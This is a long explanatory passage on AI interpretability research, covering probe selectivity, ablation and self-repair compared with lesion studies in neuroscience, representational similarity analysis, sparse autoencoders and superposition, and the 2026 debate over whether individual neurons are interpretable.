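Critics soon questioned the random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. The control task therefore leaves out the role that context plays in the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out a property by prompting the model. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective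 method compared by that measure, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule produces a longer message, so the message's length reflects both accuracy and effort, and the probe requires less tuning.

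Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, so position cannot explain everything they detect. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

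### Information that nothing uses

A perfectly selective probe still leaves open whether the network uses what the probe has found. Suppose a property varies along a direction $d$, and every later matrix $W$ that reads the activation satisfies $Wd = 0$. For any number $c$,

$$W(h + c\,d) = Wh$$

The property can then take any value without affecting the output, even though a linear probe can recover it exactly. Real cases are less clear-cut, because later layers may use a direction weakly or only on certain inputs.

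Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain scans. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain that neuroscientists interpret activity patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world. A classifier shows that the information is there, but not that the brain uses it. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested this in people who were categorising objects. They trained a classifier on each small region of the scans to find where the visual category could be decoded, then checked whether the same classifier could predict how people categorised the objects. They reasoned that if the brain uses a region's activity, objects whose patterns lie far from the classifier's boundary should be easier to categorise. In his thesis, Grootswagers (2022) reports that this distance predicted reaction times and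 accuracy.

Researchers could decode category throughout the visual brain, but only some of those locations predicted behaviour, most strongly the anterior ventral temporal cortex. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the brain uses the information, but it is still a correlation. A region might predict behaviour because it receives a copy of a signal that the brain uses elsewhere.

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes from it. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing, which erases a property from the activations, much as a projection does, and measures how the model's predictions change. The properties that probes decoded most accurately were not reliably the ones whose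 erasure changed predictions most. A high probe score is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but is weak evidence on its own that the model uses the property.

### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

A lesion tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on a brain region. Neuroscientists can destroy the tissue permanently or silence it temporarily with drugs, cooling or light. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) identified a serious problem with the long-standing view that temporary silencing is the cleaner method because it gives the brain no time to adapt.

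Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes a discovery that began with an accident. Researchers had trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol, the rats could no longer do this. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed that area on purpose and tested the rat ten days later. It pressed the lever correctly, even though it hadn't practiced since the injury.

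Otchy and colleagues worked out the reason in zebra finches. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of song. Five birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others, injected with muscimol in Nif, typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as the early babbling of young birds or the songs of adults without an HVC. Injections just above Nif had no such effect.

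The team then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell sharply at once and recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its earlier form. The birds could sing without Nif, but HVC needed time to adjust to losing its input. Otchy and colleagues call such an input permissive, because the downstream circuit needs it in place but gets no essential information from it. Suddenly silencing a permissive region can make it look instructive, as if it supplied information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

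### Ablation and self-repair

Researchers usually ablate a network component by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). All three resemble the sudden silencing of neurons, since the network's weights do not adapt afterwards. Other components can still compensate within the same forward pass. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had never had to work with missing units.

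Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for individual attention heads. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then ablated the head and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

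If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the ablated head had contributed 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The change in the logit is then

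$$0.02 \times 12 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.27$$

Normalisation has hidden nearly half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output, and two other heads partly suppress it. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the suppression weakened, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

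Backup heads, which do more of the copying when the name movers are missing, contribute much of the rest. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name movers changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The same pattern occurs in animals. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, losing one causes an animal only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones.

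A backup head that does nothing in the intact network looks like an irrelevant one. To tell them apart, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Their ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting more than the amount of damage. To use it, the researcher must already know the main components.

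Whether backups really lie dormant is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. They treat an intervention as a dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the ablated component carries its normal signal, at 0 it carries none, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer. They find that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

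$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes −1 in the intact model, working against the right answer, and +1 once the signal is removed. The rule connecting the component to the signal is the same in both cases, but someone who compared only those two points might conclude that a backup mechanism had switched on. Testing intermediate doses can distinguish the two explanations, since a switch's contribution should stay flat and then jump.

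Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false statements. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at other doses well. On the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that these components don't act as switches. It may not extend to components in general, because the team chose the 81 for their links to words about truth and falsehood, and the line holds only within the signal's normal range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two teams measured different quantities on different tasks.

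Models can also recover from damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences and found that the models often continued corrupted ones correctly. Removing attention heads from any one layer, even all eight, had little effect on average. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as related to self-repair but a separate problem.

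Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Silencing Nif in finches made it look essential for a song the birds could produce without it, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is. Network ablation can also overstate importance, because it can put the model into a state that no input would produce, and later components may then fail for unrelated reasons. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and suggest holding the normalisation fixed. They are less worried about studies that only need to find the important components, since a few components matter so much that partial repair will not hide them, though borderline components may still be misclassified.

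### From single cells to populations

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron makes little sense, because neuron 12 in one need not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty comparing two brains. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, compares how differently each system responds to different stimuli. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli, computes the distance between each system's responses to every pair, and correlates the two lists of distances.

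Suppose a network with two neurons responds to a cat, a dog and a car with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 3). A network with three neurons responds with (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 8, 6).

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 10 |
| Dog and car | 4.24 | 8.49 |

Each number in the second list is double the corresponding number in the first, so the correlation is 1, even though the networks differ in size and no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. The same calculation can compare two layers, two stages of training, or a network and a brain.

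The result depends on the stimuli. Almost any vision system separates animals from vehicles, so three pictures like these would make most systems look alike. The result also depends on the coordinates, since stretching the activation space can change both distances and cosines. Two systems with the same distances may also use the information differently, so this method, like a probe, can show that information is present but not how the system uses it, if at all.

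Representational similarity analysis belongs to a broader shift in neuroscience from single cells to populations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task information after excluding the individually selective neurons. A search for selective cells would have missed this information. Neuroscientists next studied dynamics, the way population activity changes over time. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half of a motor-planning area in mice, and activity there recovered quickly afterward. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This indicates that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the tuning of single cells would not have revealed.

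Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability has followed a similar path. Early studies of image classifiers found neurons that responded to objects and other recognisable concepts, but later studies found that a neuron's selectivity was an unreliable guide to its importance. Researchers then moved on to directions, learned features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations. Hu and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that whatever a method finds is the mechanism, and they propose five principles for testing claims about mechanisms.

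The parallel is convincing for the shift from studying single cells to studying populations, although some researchers in 2026 are again arguing that single neurons can be interpretable. It is weaker for dynamics. Recurrent networks have states that evolve over time, and researchers have studied their trajectories since at least 2013. A transformer, by contrast, has no ongoing activity between inputs. The nearest equivalent is the sequence of states across its layers or across the tokens it generates, and it's unclear how far methods for continuous brain activity apply to either.

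### Where brains and networks differ

Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce a single measured error. Neuroscientists don't know the brain's learning rules as precisely, and many doubt that brains use gradient descent. Interpretability researchers have the advantage of knowing what the training rewarded and being able to save copies of the network along the way. But the difference also means that a network's layout carries less information. Shuffling the neurons in a feed-forward layer, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. The moving window that Grootswagers and colleagues used works because neighbouring brain tissue often does related work, whereas the numbering of a network's neurons doesn't show which ones do related work.

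Brains also contain many types of cell, which differ in shape, chemistry and active genes. Experimenters can use genetic markers to silence one type and spare its neighbours. The neurons in a feed-forward layer all apply the same activation function and differ only in their weights, so researchers must sort them by behaviour. Labels based on behaviour can depend on the texts used. For example, Rushing and Nanda note that some "backup" heads also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation.

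Brains grow and keep rewiring while the animal is using them, whereas developers normally fix a network's layers and heads before training and freeze its weights afterwards. HVC had days to adjust to the loss of Nif, but an ablated network can adjust only within a single forward pass, and it will respond in the same way the next time. Similar findings may therefore have different causes. Evolution may have favoured brains that can survive an injury, but that cannot explain why language models compensate for missing heads. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it if an earlier one has not. They also point out that induction heads, which would seem to fit this account, do not appear to have backups.

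## Where do sparse autoencoders come from, and what do they find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without labels, so it may find properties that nobody thought to look for. A probe, by contrast, finds the direction for a property that a researcher has already chosen and labelled. An SAE relies on the assumption that only a few of a network's many features are active on any one input. Vision researchers developed that assumption in the 1990s, and much of the mathematics came from signal processing.

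### From the visual cortex to dictionaries

Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a possible reason, which was that the cortex describes each scene with as few active cells as it can. They took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and had a program rewrite each patch $x$ as a weighted sum of learned patterns $d_i$, minimising

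$$\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the patch. The function $S$ grows with the size of each weight $a_i$, so the second term penalizes using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program alternated between finding the best weights for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

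The procedure produced short, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to those that cortical cells respond to most strongly, although nothing in it refers to edges. Principal component analysis, which does not optimize for sparsity, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch when applied to the same kind of data. Optimizing for sparsity is therefore enough to produce edge-like patterns from natural images, although the brain may learn them another way.

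In signal processing, a set of patterns like this is called a dictionary, and fitting one to data is called dictionary learning. A dictionary can have more patterns than the data has dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a direct continuation of this work. An intermediate step came in 2018, when Arora and colleagues rewrote each word's vector as a sum of at most five patterns from a dictionary of about 2,000. They found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" combined separate patterns for its separate senses.

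Compressed sensing, a theory that Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed in the mid-2000s, explains why such a description can be recovered. If a signal has $n$ possible components but only $k$ are active, a constant multiple of $k\ln(n/k)$ random measurements is enough to recover it. For a million possible features with 100 active at a time, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 920, so a residual stream with several thousand entries could in principle carry a million features. But engineers who use compressed sensing know the dictionary and can choose the measurements, while interpretability researchers have only the activations and must work out the dictionary from them.

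### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that stores three features in two numbers has to let them overlap. Suppose it spaces them 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read the features back, take the dot product of the activation with each direction and apply ReLU.

| Features active at 1 | Activation | Dot products | Readings after ReLU |
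|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its reading is exact. When two are active, each adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from the other's, so both read at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are active.

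No other choice of weights solves the problem. The vector that reads feature 1 must be perpendicular to $v_2$ if the reading is to stay at 1 whether or not feature 2 is also active. By the same argument it must be perpendicular to $v_3$, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. A slower algorithm could search for the smallest non-negative amounts that reproduce the activation, and it would find the right answer when two features are active, but not when three are.

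Recovering the features therefore depends on sparsity. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, only about 1% of the inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, 57% do.

Adding more features makes the errors worse. With five directions spaced 72 degrees apart, activating features 1 and 3 gives readings of 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and isn't active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of this kind of confusion, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". Even a single active feature now produces readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours, so the reader must subtract a threshold before applying ReLU.

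*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), tested whether training would produce such an arrangement by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

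This result shows that gradient descent can produce superposition when features are sparse, but the researchers had chosen the features in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. Toy models had suggested that the most common and most important features get their own neurons, while rarer ones share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for both arrangements in real models and found examples of each, including a neuron that responds only to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases.

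### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation $x$ from one place in a trained network and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder performs the reading step from the example, with the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ acting as the threshold. Its output $f$ usually has many more entries than $x$. Researchers often call these entries latents, to keep them apart from the features that the network itself uses. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by $f$. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce

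$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

As with the photographs, one term measures the reconstruction error and the other penalises activity. The main change is the encoder. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best weights for each patch, while an SAE computes them in one step. The SAE is therefore fast enough to process billions of activations, but it makes errors that a search could avoid, for example when two of the three features are active.

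Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. The penalty also makes active latents too small. If a single feature is active with a true value of 1, its latent $f$ minimises $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

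After training, the researcher collects the texts that activate each latent most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the texts have in common. The loss rewards a compact reconstruction but doesn't measure whether a latent makes sense to humans or whether later layers use it.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

An early report on using SAEs to undo superposition appeared on 13 December 2022, according to GreaterWrong's *Superposition* page. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which starts from the claim that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and their main SAE had 4,096 latents, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A human rater scored a sample of neurons and latents on a 14-point scale. The median latent scored 12 and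 the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although they had trained the SAE only on text. To steer with such a latent, one sets it to a chosen value $c$ and changes the activation accordingly:

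$$x' = x+(c-f_i)\,d_i$$

This is vector addition with a direction from the dictionary, and the amount added depends on how active the latent already was. When the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but weaker evidence about the latent's ordinary role, because the setting was so far outside the normal range.

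The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE, and about 65% of that SAE's latents never became active. The reconstructions were also imperfect. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The missing part of an activation may therefore contain much that the model uses to predict text.

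The training text also affects how useful the features are. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that, of the datasets its researchers tried on Llama-3-8B, a collection of chat conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in an SAE with 512 latents. In an SAE with 4,096, they found three, including one that responded mainly to digits. Training favours such splits because they can reduce reconstruction error without making more latents active at once. Suppose two kinds of base64 text produce activations of length 1, each 20 degrees from their shared centre. A single latent pointing along the centre fails to reconstruct about 12% of each activation's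 squared length. Two latents, one for each kind, can reconstruct both activations fully, with only one latent active at a time.

Splitting does little harm if a researcher only wants to find concepts, since it just adds detail. But the number of latents for a concept then depends partly on the dictionary's size. In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that apparently basic latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into directions related to scientists, Germany and fame.

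Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone relying on a single latent. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. A latent may activate on nearly every word beginning with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the word "short" activates both at 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$.

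Training can therefore favour the absorbed version even if the network uses two separate features. The resulting latent seems to fit its description but has exceptions that are hard to predict. If the latent detected deception instead of the letter S, a monitor based on it might miss some kinds of deception altogether.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights are random before training. If the latents were simply the network's features, these starting weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs that used the ReLU and penalty described above were more consistent than those that kept a fixed number of latents active for each input.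 Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the model's features.

A partial reply is that two SAEs may find the same structure but divide it differently. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual latents were unstable across training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. The three vectors from the earlier example show how this can happen. If a network stores a circular feature, like the days of the week, in a plane, one SAE might cover the circle with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300. The closest pairs have a cosine of only 0.5, so a comparison of single latents would find no good match, even though both sets span the same plane.

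This is less reassuring when the subspace is large. Any sufficiently large collection of latents spans the whole activation space, so agreement between large subspaces is guaranteed and provides little evidence about the network. Agreement on a plane within a 4,096-dimensional space would be impressive. Even then, monitoring or steering a single property requires choosing a direction within the subspace.

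The geometry between latents also matters. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* points out that a list of separate sparse features loses their arrangement, including the rotation that takes each weekday to the next. Goodfire's researchers have turned to methods that recover small subspaces instead of single directions. In their vision models, "rabbit" occupies a few dimensions, with ears in one region and faces in another. The company says this avoids some SAE failures, but its account is not an independent test.

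### Interpretable latents in a random network

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. The resulting latents scored about as high on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. In these tests, a language model describes a latent from examples, then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random networks largely preserve. Different tokens start with different embedding vectors, and random matrices tend to keep distinct vectors distinct. An SAE can then learn a latent for the token "dog". The description "the word dog" is accurate and passes the test, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned to do.

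SAEs can still be useful despite this finding, and Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They object that researchers often cannot tell from average scores whether a particular SAE has found any. Researchers can address this by reporting a random network's score alongside the trained network's, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random tags for probes. The criticism applies less to the Golden Gate latent, because it responds to both photographs of the bridge and its name, which is unlikely to be a property of the raw tokens.

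### Was the cat-and-car neuron a mistake?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this judgement was largely wrong. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced neuron 4e:55 as an example of one that responds to both cats and cars. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. He doesn't deny that neurons respond to varied inputs, but he disputes that the combinations are arbitrary.

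He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The 2020 article had ruled out a subtle shared property. The new description has the advantage of covering objects that the old one left out, but it is less obvious how it explains the neuron's response to cat legs.

Cammarata has a general explanation for such cases, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines unrelated features because they rarely occur together.

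He retrained the image model InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the improved version, he rates 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also reports that networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly legible. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated things. This is the strongest part of his case because he changed the suspected cause and observed the result.

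His figures for language models come from having people and AI tools examine samples of neurons:

| Model | Share that Cammarata considers interpretable | What he counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons, by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% with one main meaning | A random sample of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit |

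The second row comes from Hindustan Times. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the definitions add more uncertainty than the sampling does. In Qwen3 each neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two such poles, and those two may do different jobs. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata himself says the exact share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

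Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that last choice. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also told Hindustan Times it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when active alongside a neuron for socks, and describing each separately would not reveal this.

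A description of what a neuron responds to may be too loose, because an ingenious enough observer can find a common theme in almost any list. But Cammarata has examples where the link was real. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" and also to base64 strings, which turned out to contain words with "pr" when he decoded them. Researchers can distinguish real links from invented ones by writing the description first and then testing it on new text.

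### Replies from the neuron side

Cammarata's co-workers ran tests of this kind in a follow-up paper in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That model was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. These are fairly easy to tell apart, since a passage about the richest 1%, for example, differs from most random passages in many ways.

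Predicting the strength of the activity is harder. When Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions clearly contain real information. Most neurons had one dominant role, but the team accepts that some are polysemantic.

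They also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, matter little. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on LessWrong, tested whether this holds for other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with model size in the three other families of models without expert blocks.

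The same post reports that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the count includes a shared block that they had left untouched. These findings do not contradict the claim that individual neurons can be described, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But they make Nanda's point about completeness more pressing, because explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model might require describing hundreds of thousands of neurons and their combinations.

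Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defend neurons on different grounds. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its effect is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts.

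Neurons also require no extra training, unlike SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods. These neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

Even if Cammarata is right, researchers will still need a way to find directions, because his claim is about the neurons in the feed-forward parts. The residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate latent, has no neurons, and its individual entries have no special status. Even Goodfire's Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects no single tool to work best everywhere. He considers the feed-forward parts fairly sparse and tractable already, but favours subspace methods for the residual stream and, for attention,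 a separate way of breaking down the weights.

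## What did it take from software reverse engineering?

A software reverse engineer usually has only a program's binary and tries to recover from it what the program does and how. Interpretability researchers borrowed this aim more than any particular technique. In his 2022 note, Olah matched the parts of the job to the parts of a network:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters (the weights) |
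| Processor or virtual machine that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, or the place in memory that holds it | Neuron or feature direction |

The architecture sets which operations a network performs, such as attention and addition to the residual stream. The weights determine what the network computes with those operations, just as a program determines whether a processor runs a spreadsheet or plays chess.

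Olah used the comparison to explain how people could understand a function with so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different prompts of only ten tokens. Programmers face the same problem, and they read the code instead of testing every input. The code is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs, and a network's weights are a finite description too. Olah accepted that this description may be enormous, but so is a compiled operating system, and people often manage to understand those eventually. A finite description doesn't guarantee a short explanation, though. For example, a long table of random numbers is finite but can't be explained briefly.

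Olah also argued that finding a network's variables may be the central task. A statement such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers have no variable names, so they must decide which stretches of memory belong together and then what each one holds. Hardware operates on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in each byte, which makes this easier. Olah thought activation functions similarly make a network more likely to align features with neurons, though polysemantic neurons show that this often fails. He thought a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to follow than even one written as a single giant function.

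### Reading, tracing and decompiling

In static analysis, a reverse engineer reads the instructions without running the program. In dynamic analysis, the engineer runs it under a debugger, records what is in memory and changes values to see what happens. A decompiler translates the binary into something like source code.

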